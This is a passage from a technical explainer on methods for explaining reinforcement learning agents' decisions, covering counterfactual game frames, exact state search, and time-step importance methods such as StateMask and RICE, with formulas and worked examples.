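The penalty reduced the area of the change, and predicting the saliency map did more to raise validity. But even the full method changed more than half of the pixels at least slightly. SAFE-RL discourages changes outside the salient areas but doesn't prevent them. It also doesn't guarantee that the action will change. Validity was 94% to 100% in Pong, but 46% to 57% in Space Invaders and 39% to 43% in Ms. Pac-Man.

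Samadi and colleagues also tested Olson's method and got very different results from Huber's. Validity ranged from 71% to 100%, reaching 100% for two of the three agents in both Space Invaders and Ms. Pac-Man. But the researchers found repeated scenes in the images generated for those two games. A generator that memorised one suitable frame for each action would have perfect validity, but its images would explain nothing about the original frame. Validity is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how much of the original frame is preserved.

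The saliency map can also bias the explanation. If the map misses an object that the agent depends on, the penalty discourages the generator from changing that object. The counterfactual will then seem to confirm the map, but it is not independent evidence because the map was used to generate it.

Research on image classifiers has moved towards diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. *FiRe* (2026) describes them as a major direction for counterfactual images. *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) confines a diffusion model's changes to the regions that matter for the classifier's decision, much as SAFE-RL does for agents.

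### Exact answers for small games

Elashkin and Grumberg (2025), in *STACHE*, avoid generated images altogether and search the variables of the game state. In Taxi, a simple grid game, these are the taxi's row and column, the passenger's location and the destination. The distance between two states is the sum of the differences in numerical variables, plus 1 for every other variable that differs:

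$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in \text{numerical}} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in \text{categorical}} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j]$$

The search tries every state at distance 1, then every state at distance 2, and so on. It stops after completing the first distance at which the agent acts differently. All the closer states lead to the original action, so no smaller change would alter it. The search finds every counterfactual at this minimum distance, and each one is certain to change the action because the search has checked what the agent does in that state.

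STACHE also maps the robustness region, the set of all states that can be reached from the original by single steps without changing the agent's action along the way. In one Taxi state, the taxi is at the passenger's location and should pick the passenger up. For a trained agent, the region around this state contained three states that differed only in the destination. Moving either the taxi or the passenger made the agent drive instead. This is sensible, because a pickup requires the two to be together and doesn't depend on the destination.

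In another state, the taxi had to drive south towards the passenger. The region contained only one state when the half-trained agent wrongly drove north, and 125 when the agent was fully trained. A small region can therefore indicate either a decision that is rightly precise or one that is fragile, and telling them apart requires knowing the game.

STACHE's guarantees depend on how the user describes the state. In Taxi, the passenger's location is a category, so moving the passenger from the top-left landmark to the one four rows down and three columns across counts as a distance of 1. If the state used coordinates, the same move would count as 7, and a different change might be the smallest.

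The method also becomes impractical when there are too many nearby states to check, and it requires meaningful variables. For an agent that sees only pixels, a researcher would have to change the game's internal variables and render a new frame from them.

### States that the game may never reach

Even an exact search can return an impossible state. Taxi has 500 combinations of variable values, but only 404 can occur. The other 96 include a passenger waiting at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else. Elashkin and Grumberg accept such states because they are useful for probing the agent's logic, but they may also be outside the agent's training distribution.

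Images can have the same problem even when they look realistic. A Ms. Pac-Man frame might combine a set of eaten pills and a position that no route through the maze could have produced together. The discriminators in GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL test whether a frame resembles real ones but don't check whether the game's rules allow it.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, add that two states can look alike but be many actions apart. In one of their test games, the agent has to line up with a dragon on a 5 by 5 grid and shoot it, with trees and walls in the way. A state without one of the trees looks almost the same, but reaching it may require walking to the tree and chopping it down. RACCER therefore measures distance by the number of actions needed to get from one state to the other. It runs a tree search from the current state to find a future state where the agent takes the desired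 action. It favours short routes that the agent would probably follow and that still lead to the desired action despite randomness in the game.

In this game, 76% of the states GANterfactual-RL generated were possible under the rules, but only 47% were possible when the agent had trained for a tenth as long. A search of up to 20 actions almost never reached the generated states. Gajcin and Dusparic adapted a method designed for images to a game with discrete variables, which may explain some of the poor results. RACCER's states were always possible, but it found a counterfactual in only 75% of cases. In most of the remaining cases, a well-trained agent would never take the requested action. For example, if the dragon is in the rightmost column, the agent never needs to move left. GANterfactual-RL still produced a state for every such request, which could give the false impression that the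 agent sometimes takes that action.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, found a similar trade-off in a simulated bike-sharing system. A version of GANterfactual-RL for non-image data took more than half a day to train but then produced a counterfactual in under a millisecond. Only 82% of its counterfactual states were plausible, meaning they obeyed rules such as that no station can hold more bikes than its capacity. Three versions of RACCER needed no training and produced only plausible states, but took 35 to 191 seconds per counterfactual.

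Whether reachability matters depends on the purpose of the explanation. Someone who wants to know how to make the agent act differently needs a state they can bring about, but someone asking why the agent avoided a pill may learn more from a frame without the ghost, even if the ghost could not leave in the next 20 moves. *RACCER* searches forward from the present, while one of the newer versions goes back several steps and tries different past actions. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also works backwards. It trains a model of the environment to generate the earlier state from which a different action would have followed.

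A counterfactual chosen from real frames always shows a state the game can reach, but it is often less similar to the original frame. Olson and colleagues tested this approach by searching 25 million recorded frames for the one where the agent's internal state was most similar but its action was different. Even then, the best match sometimes had many more or fewer aliens, or came from a game that had just restarted. For the agent that could not see its own ship, one match showed the ship in a new place, which wrongly suggested that the ship's position mattered.

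### Many counterfactuals for one decision

An agent may have several equally small reasons to act differently. It might turn left if a ghost disappeared, if a pill appeared or if a corridor were open, but a single picture would show only one of these. Goyal and colleagues measured how much their explanations depended on the second image. When they used different photographs of the same species, the most important cell in the original photograph was the same 78% of the time. When they used different species, it was the same only 42% of the time. Some of the disagreement between species is appropriate, because the features that distinguish an auklet from a cormorant may not be the ones that distinguish it from a gull. The 22% disagreement within a species is harder to justify, since the question stayed the same and only the example changed.

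STACHE returns every counterfactual at the minimum distance, but the generative methods usually show only one. Researchers also have to choose which alternative action to explain. Olson and colleagues found that the nearest code with a different action often produced little or no visible change, so for their user study they chose the action that required the largest change to the code. The resulting pictures were easier to interpret but no longer typical of the small changes that could alter the agent's decision.

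A counterfactual image can also reflect the generator's training rather than the agent's policy. In the highway simulator, SAFE-RL showed that a car would slow down if other vehicles surrounded it, and Samadi and colleagues took such images as a sign that the agent's policy was rational. But training rewards the generator for images that look like ordinary traffic, so it would be less likely to draw a few odd pixels on the verge, even if they also made the agent slow down. The image therefore shows that one sensible change alters the action, but it doesn't rule out that the agent also responds to irrelevant details.

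Generators can also add details that merely accompany an action. In a Pong image meant to show why an agent would move up instead of down, Olson's method changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. The agent may have used the score, or the generator may have learned that the new score and moving up tended to occur together.

The Space Invaders agent that could not see its ship provides some evidence that generators don't add such details indiscriminately. In the examples from both Olson's method and GANterfactual-RL, the images for this agent left the ship where it was, while those for the normal agent sometimes moved it. A faithful explanation should show this difference. However, the test covers only one large, known flaw in an agent. Olson and colleagues also used a $\lambda$ of 100 for the flawed agent and 50 for most others, so their images for the two agents came from differently tuned generators.

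A more direct check would be to undo the changes one at a time. Suppose a generated frame removes a ghost and slightly darkens a wall, and the agent turns right instead of left. If putting the ghost back makes the agent turn left again, the ghost mattered. If only restoring the wall's original shade makes it turn left, it would be wrong to attribute the new action to the ghost's removal. Neither Huber and colleagues nor Samadi and colleagues report such a check, although each test would require only one more run of the agent.

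## Learning which moments matter: how StateMask works

The methods so far explain single actions, but a game can contain thousands of them, and most may make no difference to how it ends. To find the time steps that decided the final reward, a researcher could replace the agent's action at each step in turn and replay the rest of the game.

Testing each step of a 1,000-step game with 50 replays takes 50,000 replays and explains only that game. It can also miss steps that matter together, like the two interchangeable rooks in the chess example. Testing every combination is impractical, since the actions in just 20 steps can be kept or replaced in over a million ways. Researchers have therefore looked for shortcuts.

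### Reading importance off the Q-values

Some agents already estimate how much each action is worth. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, used these estimates to choose moments for short summaries of an agent's play. They score a state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The gap is small for a driver choosing a turn in a city, who loses little by taking the next one, but large at a highway exit, where missing it can cause a long delay. Amir and Amir acknowledge that the score is sensitive to the number of possible actions. One disastrous action is enough to make a moment look critical, even though the agent would never take it.

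Jacq, Ferret and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy-MDPs*, compare the best action with the average result of a default policy $\pi_d$, which can simply act at random. They call the difference the lazy-gap:

$$G(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_d}[Q(s,a)]$$

The table compares these scores, and the gap between the two best actions, for some invented Q-values.

| Q-values of four actions | Best minus worst | Best minus second best | Lazy-gap, random default |
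|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |

Only the lazy-gap separates all four rows. An agent that always picks a best action has a state value of 1 in every row, so ranking moments by $V(s)$ would not separate any of them. The value can also be high when the agent's next moves can't affect the result, as after a kill shot in Pong. *StateMask* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless uses a ranking by $V(s)$ as one of its baselines. The paper attributes this ranking to HIGHLIGHTS and to a 2018 paper on "critical states" by Sandy Huang and colleagues, although HIGHLIGHTS uses the gap between Q-values.

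Jacq and colleagues built the lazy-gap into training. Their agent has an extra "lazy" action that lets the default policy choose the move, and it is penalized whenever it chooses a move itself. The best strategy is to take control only where the lazy-gap exceeds the penalty. In Breakout, the trained agent took control just before the ball reached the paddle, and in Bowling it did so while aiming. Jacq and colleagues consider the states where the agent takes control important, although the 2025 survey by Cheng and colleagues describes them as unimportant.

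In a grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a treasure, the lazy-gap was large only at those actions. The gap between the two best actions marked every state along the best route as important, while the gap between the best and worst actions mostly reflected how close the agent was to the treasure.

Training in this way produces a new agent, so it can't explain an existing one. Jacq and colleagues distinguish the interpretability they offer from explanation, which would answer "why" questions. A researcher can still compute the lazy-gap from an existing agent's Q-values, but many agents don't output Q-values, and those that do may estimate them badly. Even perfect Q-values cover only a single changed action followed by normal play, so they miss the joint effects of changing several actions.

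### Fitting a model to recorded games

EDGE, the method of Guo and colleagues, needs no Q-values. It fits a model to recorded observations, actions and rewards, and then reads the importance of each time step from the model's weights. A recurrent network first turns each step into a list of numbers and summarises the whole episode in another list. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs, then converts these into one number $f_t$ per step, taking into account similarities both between steps and between episodes. Finally, a linear regression predicts the final reward $y$:

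$$y = \sum_t w_t f_t + \varepsilon$$

Here $w_t$ is the importance of step $t$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Guo and colleagues put the readable weights in the last layer because some alternatives weight the input and then pass it through another network, which may use the input in ways that the weights don't reflect.

In the standard version, the weights are the same for every episode. If $w_{50}$ is large, step 50 counts as important in every game, even though the ball may be at the paddle in one game and in mid-court in another. Guo and colleagues suggest either looking for steps in a particular game that correlate strongly with the globally important ones, or using a small network to choose different weights for each episode.

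The Gaussian process also limits how much data EDGE can use. An exact fit to 1,000 episodes of 200 steps would involve a matrix with 200,000 rows, and the computation grows with the cube of that number. EDGE therefore summarises the data with a much smaller set of representative points. According to Cheng and colleagues, it still performs poorly on long games. They also object that it needs a new model for every game it explains, but this conflicts with EDGE's constant weights and with their own supplement, which describes EDGE as a global method that takes negligible time per explanation.

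The Deep State Identifier of Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos*, needs even less information. It works from videos of play and the return for each, without knowing the actions. One network, $G$, learns to predict the return from a video. Another gives each frame a number $m_t$ between 0 and 1, and its training minimises

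$$\lambda_s\, \ell\bigl(G(m \circ s), y\bigr) + \lambda_r \lVert m \rVert_1 - \lambda_v\, \ell\bigl(G((1-m) \circ s), y\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the prediction error and $m \circ s$ is the video with each frame multiplied by its number. As with Dabkowski and Gal's masks over pixels, what the mask keeps should be small but sufficient, and what it removes should be useless for the prediction. In a grid world, training became unstable when Liu and colleagues used only the first two terms. They added the third because a detector under pressure to keep few frames may drop some critical ones.

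$G$ is trained on complete videos, so masked videos are off-distribution inputs. Liu and colleagues point out that its predictions for masked videos can't be compared with a true return, because nobody can run the agent through a video with missing frames. They rely on the network to generalise.

A more basic problem for both methods is that a moment can predict the result without having caused it. In Pong, a frame in which the ball has just passed the agent's paddle predicts a lost point perfectly, but no action could save the point by then. The mistake may have come ten steps earlier. Training a model only to predict the return does not push it to give the earlier moment more weight. Its predictions also depend on which situations the recordings contain.

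### Replacing actions during play

StateMask changes the agent's actions and measures what happens. It trains a mask network that receives the same observation as the target agent at every time step and chooses whether to keep the agent's action $a_t$ or replace it:

$$\text{action played} = \begin{cases} a_t & \text{if } m_t = 0 \\ a_{\text{random}} & \text{if } m_t = 1 \end{cases}$$

StateMask picks the random action from those the agent did not choose, each with equal probability. Some games have only two actions, such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right. In these games, the replacement is always the other action.

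Cheng and colleagues treat the mask network as a second reinforcement learning agent, whose two possible actions are "keep" and "replace". The target agent becomes part of the mask network's environment, so training can link a replacement to consequences many steps later. The method requires access to the target agent's observations and the ability to query it for actions, but not access to its weights or value function. In Connect 4, where players take turns, the opponent is also part of the environment, and the mask network receives the final result even if the opponent makes the last move.

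The mask network should replace as many actions as possible without changing the target agent's average reward. Let $\pi$ be the target agent's policy, $u$ the random policy, and $k_\theta(s)$ the probability that a mask network with weights $\theta$ keeps the action in state $s$. The target agent and the mask network together form a masked agent with the policy

$$\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = k_\theta(s)\,\pi(a \mid s) + (1 - k_\theta(s))\,u(a \mid s)$$

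Write $\eta$ for the expected discounted reward over a whole game. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\ \lvert \eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi) \rvert$$

After training, $k_\theta(s)$ is the importance score. In Pong, the mask network can replace some actions while the ball is moving towards the opponent, but it has to keep the actions just before the ball reaches the agent's paddle. The trained network can score the steps of a new game without replays.

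The absolute value matters for agents that make mistakes. Suppose an agent reliably loses a point by moving the wrong way at a certain moment. A random move there would raise the masked agent's reward above the original's, so the mask network has to keep the mistake, which marks that time step as critical.

But the objective compares only average rewards. If replacing a good move lowers the average by 0.2 and replacing a bad move raises it by 0.2, replacing both leaves the average unchanged. The mask network could then mark both moves as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that StateMask may miss steps that offset each other.

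### Why the training needs a ceiling

Cheng and colleagues point out that training may oscillate without converging if it minimises the absolute value in the obvious way, by raising the masked agent's reward when it is below the target agent's and lowering it when it is above. Suppose the target agent averages 0.90, the masked agent averages 0.88, and each update changes the masked agent's reward by 0.05. The first update raises it to 0.93, the next lowers it to 0.88, and the cycle repeats.

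They avoid this by working out which updates cannot widen the gap. If the target agent's reward is 0.90 and the masked agent's is 0.80, any new reward between 0.80 and 1.00 is at least as close to the target. In general, with $\eta_{\text{old}}$ and $\eta_{\text{new}}$ for the masked agent's reward before and after an update,

$$\eta_{\text{old}} \le \eta_{\text{new}} \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} \quad \Rightarrow \quad \lvert \eta_{\text{new}} - \eta(\pi) \rvert \le \lvert \eta_{\text{old}} - \eta(\pi) \rvert$$

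Nobody knows $\eta_{\text{new}}$ before playing with the new mask network. Cheng and colleagues therefore borrow an estimate from TRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, that uses only games already played with the old one:

$$L(\theta) = \eta_{\text{old}} + \sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s) \sum_{m \in \{0,1\}} p_\theta(m \mid s)\, A_{\text{old}}(s, m)$$

Here $\rho_{\text{old}}(s)$ measures how often the old masked agent visits state $s$, with later visits counting for less. $p_\theta(m \mid s)$ is the new network's probability of keeping or replacing the action, and $A_{\text{old}}(s,m)$ is the advantage of doing so. The estimate combines the new network's choices with the old masked agent's visits, so it is accurate only if the two networks behave similarly. TRPO's theory limits the error:

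$$\lvert \eta_{\text{new}} - L(\theta) \rvert \le C \cdot \mathrm{KL}_{\max}$$

$\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$ is the largest KL divergence between the old and new networks' choices in any state, and $C$ is a constant. An update is therefore safe if both of these hold:

$$L(\theta) - C \cdot \mathrm{KL}_{\max} \ge \eta_{\text{old}}, \qquad L(\theta) + C \cdot \mathrm{KL}_{\max} \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}}$$

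In the example, an estimate of 0.86 with an error of at most 0.04 puts the new reward between 0.82 and 0.90, so the update is safe.

The conditions can hold only if the masked agent's starting reward is no higher than the target agent's. If the masked agent averages 0.95 and the target agent 0.90, the new reward would have to be at least 0.95 and at most 0.85, which is impossible. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a masked agent that outperforms the target agent, which can happen when the target agent plays badly.

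For actual training, Cheng and colleagues use a more practical version:

$$\max_\theta L(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L(\theta) \le 2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta, \quad \mathbb{E}[m] \ge c, \quad \mathbb{E}_s[\mathrm{KL}] \le \delta$$

The first constraint caps the estimated reward. The second, the sparsity constraint, makes the network replace at least a fraction $c$ of the actions. Without it, keeping every action would be a perfect solution. The third keeps the new network within a small margin $\delta$ of the old one.

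This version makes the guarantee approximate. It limits the average divergence instead of the largest, because a penalty based on the largest could make the updates very small. The sparsity constraint can also force an update that lowers the reward if the old network was replacing too few actions. In the experiments, however, the gap shrank steadily during training in all ten games.

### Alternating between the mask and the ceiling

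The training algorithm is primal-dual, which means that it alternates between improving the mask network and adjusting the penalty for breaking a constraint. The penalty has a weight $\lambda$, which starts at 0. Cheng and colleagues train the mask network with PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how much each update can change a policy:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\bigl[\operatorname{sgn}(1-\lambda)\,\min\bigl(r_t A_t,\ \operatorname{clip}(r_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr) + w\,\Pr(m_t = 1)\bigr]$$

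$A_t$ is the advantage of the network's choice at step $t$, and $r_t$ is the new probability of that choice divided by the old one. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio outside the range from 0.8 to 1.2. The last term rewards replacing actions and takes the place of the sparsity constraint. Because of the sign function, $\lambda$ only sets the direction of training, which raises the masked agent's reward when $\lambda$ is below 1 and lowers it when $\lambda$ is above 1.

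The algorithm then adjusts $\lambda$ by solving

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \lambda\,\bigl(2\eta(\pi) - \eta_{\text{old}} - \delta - L(\theta)\bigr)$$

The bracket is the ceiling minus the estimated reward. With a target reward of 0.90, an old reward of 0.80 and a $\delta$ of 0.01, the ceiling is 0.99. An estimate of 0.85 makes the bracket 0.14, so $\lambda$ falls towards 0. An estimate of 1.02 makes it −0.03, so $\lambda$ rises and eventually reverses the direction of training.

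Before training, the target agent plays 500 games without the mask network to estimate $\eta(\pi)$. In each training round, the agent plays some steps with the current mask network. The algorithm then estimates the advantages and updates the network and $\lambda$.

Cheng and colleagues set the weight $w$ on replacing actions to zero in five of the ten games they studied, including CartPole and the strategy game StarCraft II. In those games, the objective does not reward replacements, so a network that kept every action would satisfy it perfectly. The networks presumably replace some actions only because their initial choices are more or less random and training does not change them where a replacement does no harm. A middling score could therefore be left over from the start of training. When Cheng and colleagues varied $w$ between 0 and 0.01 in Pong and in You-Shall-Not-Pass, where one simulated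 robot tries to run past another, the fidelity scores barely changed, although a positive weight could increase the share of actions replaced.

### RICE: a bonus for every masked step

Most of this machinery exists because the masked agent might earn more than the target agent. *RICE* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) removes it by assuming that the masked agent never does. The gap is then $\eta(\pi) - \eta(\pi_\theta)$, so maximising the masked agent's reward minimises it. RICE's main purpose is to improve agents by training them further from critical time steps, so it needs an efficient way to find those steps.

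The assumption is that a random action never has a positive average advantage over the target agent's policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}[A^\pi(s,a)] \le 0 \quad \text{for every state } s$$

The invented Pong moment from the beginning satisfies it, since its three advantages (+0.13, −0.17 and −0.47) average −0.17.

The proof uses the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. An action's advantage is the expected value of its immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state:

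$$A^\pi(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t)]$$

Now add up these advantages over a game played by the masked agent, discounting each by $\gamma^t$. The value of the second state appears twice, once as $+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)$ from the first step and once as $-\gamma V^\pi(s_1)$ from the second, so it cancels. The same happens to every later state. What remains is the masked agent's discounted reward minus the value of the starting state, and the average of that value is the target agent's expected reward. This gives the lemma:

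$$\eta(\pi_\theta) - \eta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t A^\pi(s_t, a_t)\Bigr] = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_\theta}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[A^\pi(s,a)]$$

where $d_\theta$ describes how the masked agent divides its time among states, again with later steps counting for less. The masked agent's policy is a mixture of the target's policy and random play, so its average advantage in any state splits into two parts:

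$$k_\theta(s)\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[A^\pi(s,a)] + (1 - k_\theta(s))\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim u}[A^\pi(s,a)]$$

The first part is zero because an action's advantage is measured relative to the policy's average. The second part is never positive under the assumption. The difference is at most zero, so $\eta(\pi_\theta) \le \eta(\pi)$.

Maximising the reward alone would again lead the mask network to keep everything. RICE therefore adds a bonus $\alpha$ for every masked step, meaning every step at which the network replaces the agent's action:

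$$R'_t = R_t + \alpha\, m_t$$

Standard PPO can maximise this sum directly, so the method doesn't need $\lambda$, a ceiling or an estimate of the target agent's average reward. Training took 16.8% less time on average than with StateMask. Cheng and colleagues tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 for $\alpha$ and found that the choice had little effect on the results.

The bonus resembles the penalty in *Lazy-MDPs*, except that it rewards giving up control instead of penalizing taking it. If every game has the same length, the two differ only by a constant (ignoring what the agent does when it has control). If the length varies, the bonus also rewards the mask network for prolonging the game. With an $\alpha$ of 0.01 and no discounting, 100 extra masked steps would add as much reward as a point in Pong.

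### When random actions beat the agent

RICE justifies the assumption on the grounds that a trained agent should perform much better than an untrained one. That is reasonable for whole games, but the proof requires the assumption to hold in every state the masked agent visits. An agent can win most of its games and still do worse than chance in some states.

Suppose a Pong agent always moves up at a certain moment and loses the point, while staying still or moving down would save it. Moving up has a Q-value of 0, and the other two actions have Q-values of 1. The state's value is also 0, because the agent always moves up, so a random replacement has an advantage of 1. RICE's mask network gains both the point and the bonus by replacing the move, so it marks the agent's mistake as unimportant. StateMask's original objective discourages this because it penalises any change in the average reward.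 The problem can't arise with a perfect agent, since no action has a positive advantage over the best policy.

Evidence of this failure appeared before RICE, in the supplement to StateMask. Cheng and colleagues tested a variant called PPOMask, which also maximised the masked agent's reward and encouraged replacements, on four weaker agents. Three came from halfway through training, and the fourth was the weakest available penalty taker in a football game called Kick-And-Defend. The table shows the difference between the masked and original agents' average rewards, as a percentage of the original agent's.

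| Game | StateMask | PPOMask |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 2.57% | 3.86% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 5.34% | 7.53% |
| Connect 4 | 3.05% | 5.77% |
| Breakthrough | 12.89% | 28.57% |

According to the StateMask paper, PPOMask produced masked agents that played better than the originals. It could replace the moves that had caused a loss, so it failed to identify them. This is a concern for RICE, which is meant for agents that still make mistakes, although RICE's masks had similar fidelity to StateMask's in the RICE paper's own tests.

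A simple check is to compare the masked agent's average reward with the target agent's. If the masked agent earns clearly more, the assumption must be false in some state. If it doesn't, the assumption may still be false, because losses from replacing good moves can offset gains from replacing bad ones.

### Two illustrations

The two invented games below show what the bonus selects. In both, each step has two possible actions, rewards are not discounted, and the target agent always takes the correct action, so any replacement action is wrong.

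In a game of three steps, only the second matters. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it acts correctly there and 0 otherwise.

| Mask | Reward | Bonus | Total if α = 0.1 | Total if α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep, keep | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mask, keep, keep | 1 | α | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Mask, keep, mask | 1 | 2α | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Keep, mask, keep | 0 | α | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Mask, mask, mask | 0 | 3α | 0.3 | 4.5 |

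For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the best mask keeps only the second step, correctly identifying it as the one that matters. Above 1, the bonus for masking the second step exceeds the reward lost by masking it, so the network masks every step. At 0, all four masks that keep the second step are equally good. StateMask's original objective has the same four-way tie unless the sparsity constraint requires the network to mask two of the three steps.

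The bonus therefore sets how large a loss counts as negligible. If a replacement action in this game were correct half the time, masking the second step would reduce the reward by only 0.5 on average, and the network would mask it for any $\alpha$ above 0.5.

Now consider a game of two steps in which one correct action, at either step, is enough to earn the reward of 1.

| Mask | Reward | Bonus | Total |
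|---|---|---|---|
| Keep, keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Keep, mask | 1 | α | 1 + α |
| Mask, keep | 1 | α | 1 + α |
| Mask, mask | 0 | 2α | 2α |

For any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, keeping only the first action and keeping only the second tie for the best total. The mask network may learn either option, depending on chance in training, and will then score one step as essential and the other as irrelevant, though nothing in the game justifies the difference. Q-value gaps would give both steps zero, because replacing either action alone does not lower the reward, and Shapley values would give each step 0.5.

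Discounting breaks the tie, but for a reason unrelated to importance. With a $\gamma$ of 0.99, the bonus for masking is $\alpha$ at the first step and $0.99\alpha$ at the second, so the network does slightly better by masking the first. Several trained mask networks could then all give the same answer, making it look more certain than it is. A better test is to force a replacement at the step the network kept and train a new network. If the new network preserves the reward by keeping the other step, the two steps are substitutes.

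## What time-step masks have been shown to do

Cheng and colleagues tested StateMask on trained agents for ten games: three simple control tasks (CartPole, Pendulum and Pong), two robot contests (You-Shall-Not-Pass and Kick-And-Defend), three board games (Connect 4, Tic-Tac-Toe and Breakthrough), StarCraft II (with 165 possible actions) and DouDizhu (a Chinese card game in which one player faces two cooperating opponents). In each game, they checked whether the masked agent still earned the target agent's reward, and whether random actions at the steps with the highest importance scores changed the result.

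### Preserving the reward

For the first check, the target agent played 500 games alone and 500 with the mask network. The table shows the agent's average discounted reward when it played alone and how much the average differed when it played with the mask network.

| Game | Target agent's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 99.34 | 0.00% |
| StarCraft II | 0.11 | 0.40% |
| Pong | 0.20 | 0.89% |
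| Connect 4 | 0.91 | 2.09% |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | −0.13 | 2.58% |
| Pendulum | −144.16 | 5.56% |
| Tic-Tac-Toe | 0.76 | 6.43% |
| Kick-And-Defend | 0.13 | 7.78% |
| Breakthrough | 0.98 | 11.02% |
| DouDizhu | 0.40 | 14.98% |

The mean difference is 5.17%. In Breakthrough, the reward can't exceed 1, so the masked agent's reward must have dropped to about 0.87, meaning the mask network replaced some moves that mattered.

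In CartPole, the agent earns 1 for every step it keeps the pole up, for at most 500 steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, the maximum is $(1 - 0.99^{500})/0.01$, or 99.34. Both agents reached this maximum, so they balanced the pole for the full time. But a mask network that never replaced an action would also show a difference of zero, so these figures mean little without the share of actions replaced, which Cheng and colleagues chart only for Pong and You-Shall-Not-Pass.

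### A fidelity score for time steps

The second check comes from EDGE. An explanation method ranks the steps of a recorded game, and the researchers pick out an unbroken run of highly ranked steps. They replay the game up to the start of that run, substitute random actions until it ends, and then let the agent finish the game. Cheng and colleagues give the score in *RICE* as

$$\text{fidelity} = \log\frac{d}{d_{\max}} - \log\frac{l}{L}$$

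where $d$ is the average change in reward, $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change, $l$ is the length of the run and $L$ is the length of the game. Suppose that a game lasts 200 steps and its reward lies between 0 and 1. If random actions over 20 steps change the reward by 0.5, the score (with natural logarithms) is ln 0.5 − ln 0.1, or 1.61.

| Steps randomised | Change in reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
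| 20 of 200 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 10 of 200 | 0.30 | 1.79 |
| 1 of 200 | 0.03 | 1.79 |

The score measures the change in reward relative to the share of the game that is randomised. One step that shifts the reward by 3% therefore scores as high as ten steps that together shift it by 30%, even though the ten steps would matter more to someone looking for the turning point of a game.

The length of the run also depends on the method being tested. In the StateMask experiments, the researchers took the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of steps and used the longest unbroken run among them. A method that scatters its top steps across the game gets a short run, which raises its score for any given change in reward. In games that end only in a win or a loss, a single replay often leaves the reward unchanged, so the change is zero and its logarithm is undefined. The formula in *RICE* avoids most of these cases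 by averaging the change over many games before taking the logarithm.

StateMask scored higher than the lazy-gap, EDGE and a ranking by the agent's value function in all ten games and at all four percentages. Its lead over EDGE was especially large in DouDizhu and StarCraft II, which Cheng and colleagues attribute to EDGE's difficulty with long games. They suggest that value functions did badly because they give similar values to neighbouring steps. The lazy-gap was at a disadvantage in several games because the agents did not output Q-values, so the researchers had to approximate them.

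### Testing a mask with the intervention that trained it

StateMask also had an advantage, because its mask network learned from the effects of random actions and the test uses random actions too. But in training, random actions replace the agent's actions at unimportant steps, with the aim of keeping the reward the same, while in the test they replace its actions at important steps and the agent plays normally everywhere else.

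A mask network can select steps that are enough to preserve the reward when the other steps are randomised, even if randomising the selected steps wouldn't change the reward. In the invented game described earlier, one correct action at either of two steps is enough, so the network may keep only the first step. Randomising that step changes nothing, because the agent still acts correctly at the second. Since a mask can fail this test, StateMask's high scores are evidence that the steps it marks affect the reward.

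These results don't show why the steps a mask picks out matter. Masks are trained and tested with the same definition of importance, under which a step matters if a random action there changes the reward. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, an action is a list of 17 numbers that drive the robot's joints. A burst of random movements could topple a running robot at almost any moment, so a high score might reflect the difficulty of staying upright and have little to do with a decision such as when to dodge. Substituting the agent's second choice of action would be a gentler test and might pick out different steps.

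The score also covers only the top-ranked steps, so it can't reveal important steps that the mask missed. If the mask network has replaced good and bad moves whose effects cancel out, the first check won't detect the error, and the second doesn't cover those steps.

Knowledge of the games provides some independent support for StateMask's explanations. In a Connect 4 game that the agent won, StateMask marked the opening move as important, and theory confirms that starting in the centre column is an advantage. In StarCraft II, it marked the early steps, when the agent was constructing the buildings it needed for its army. It gave little importance to the last steps, when the opponent's army was gone and the agent's units would have destroyed the remaining buildings without further orders. The researchers chose these individual games as examples, so they illustrate good explanations but do not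 establish how often StateMask produces them.

### Two findings about imperfect agents

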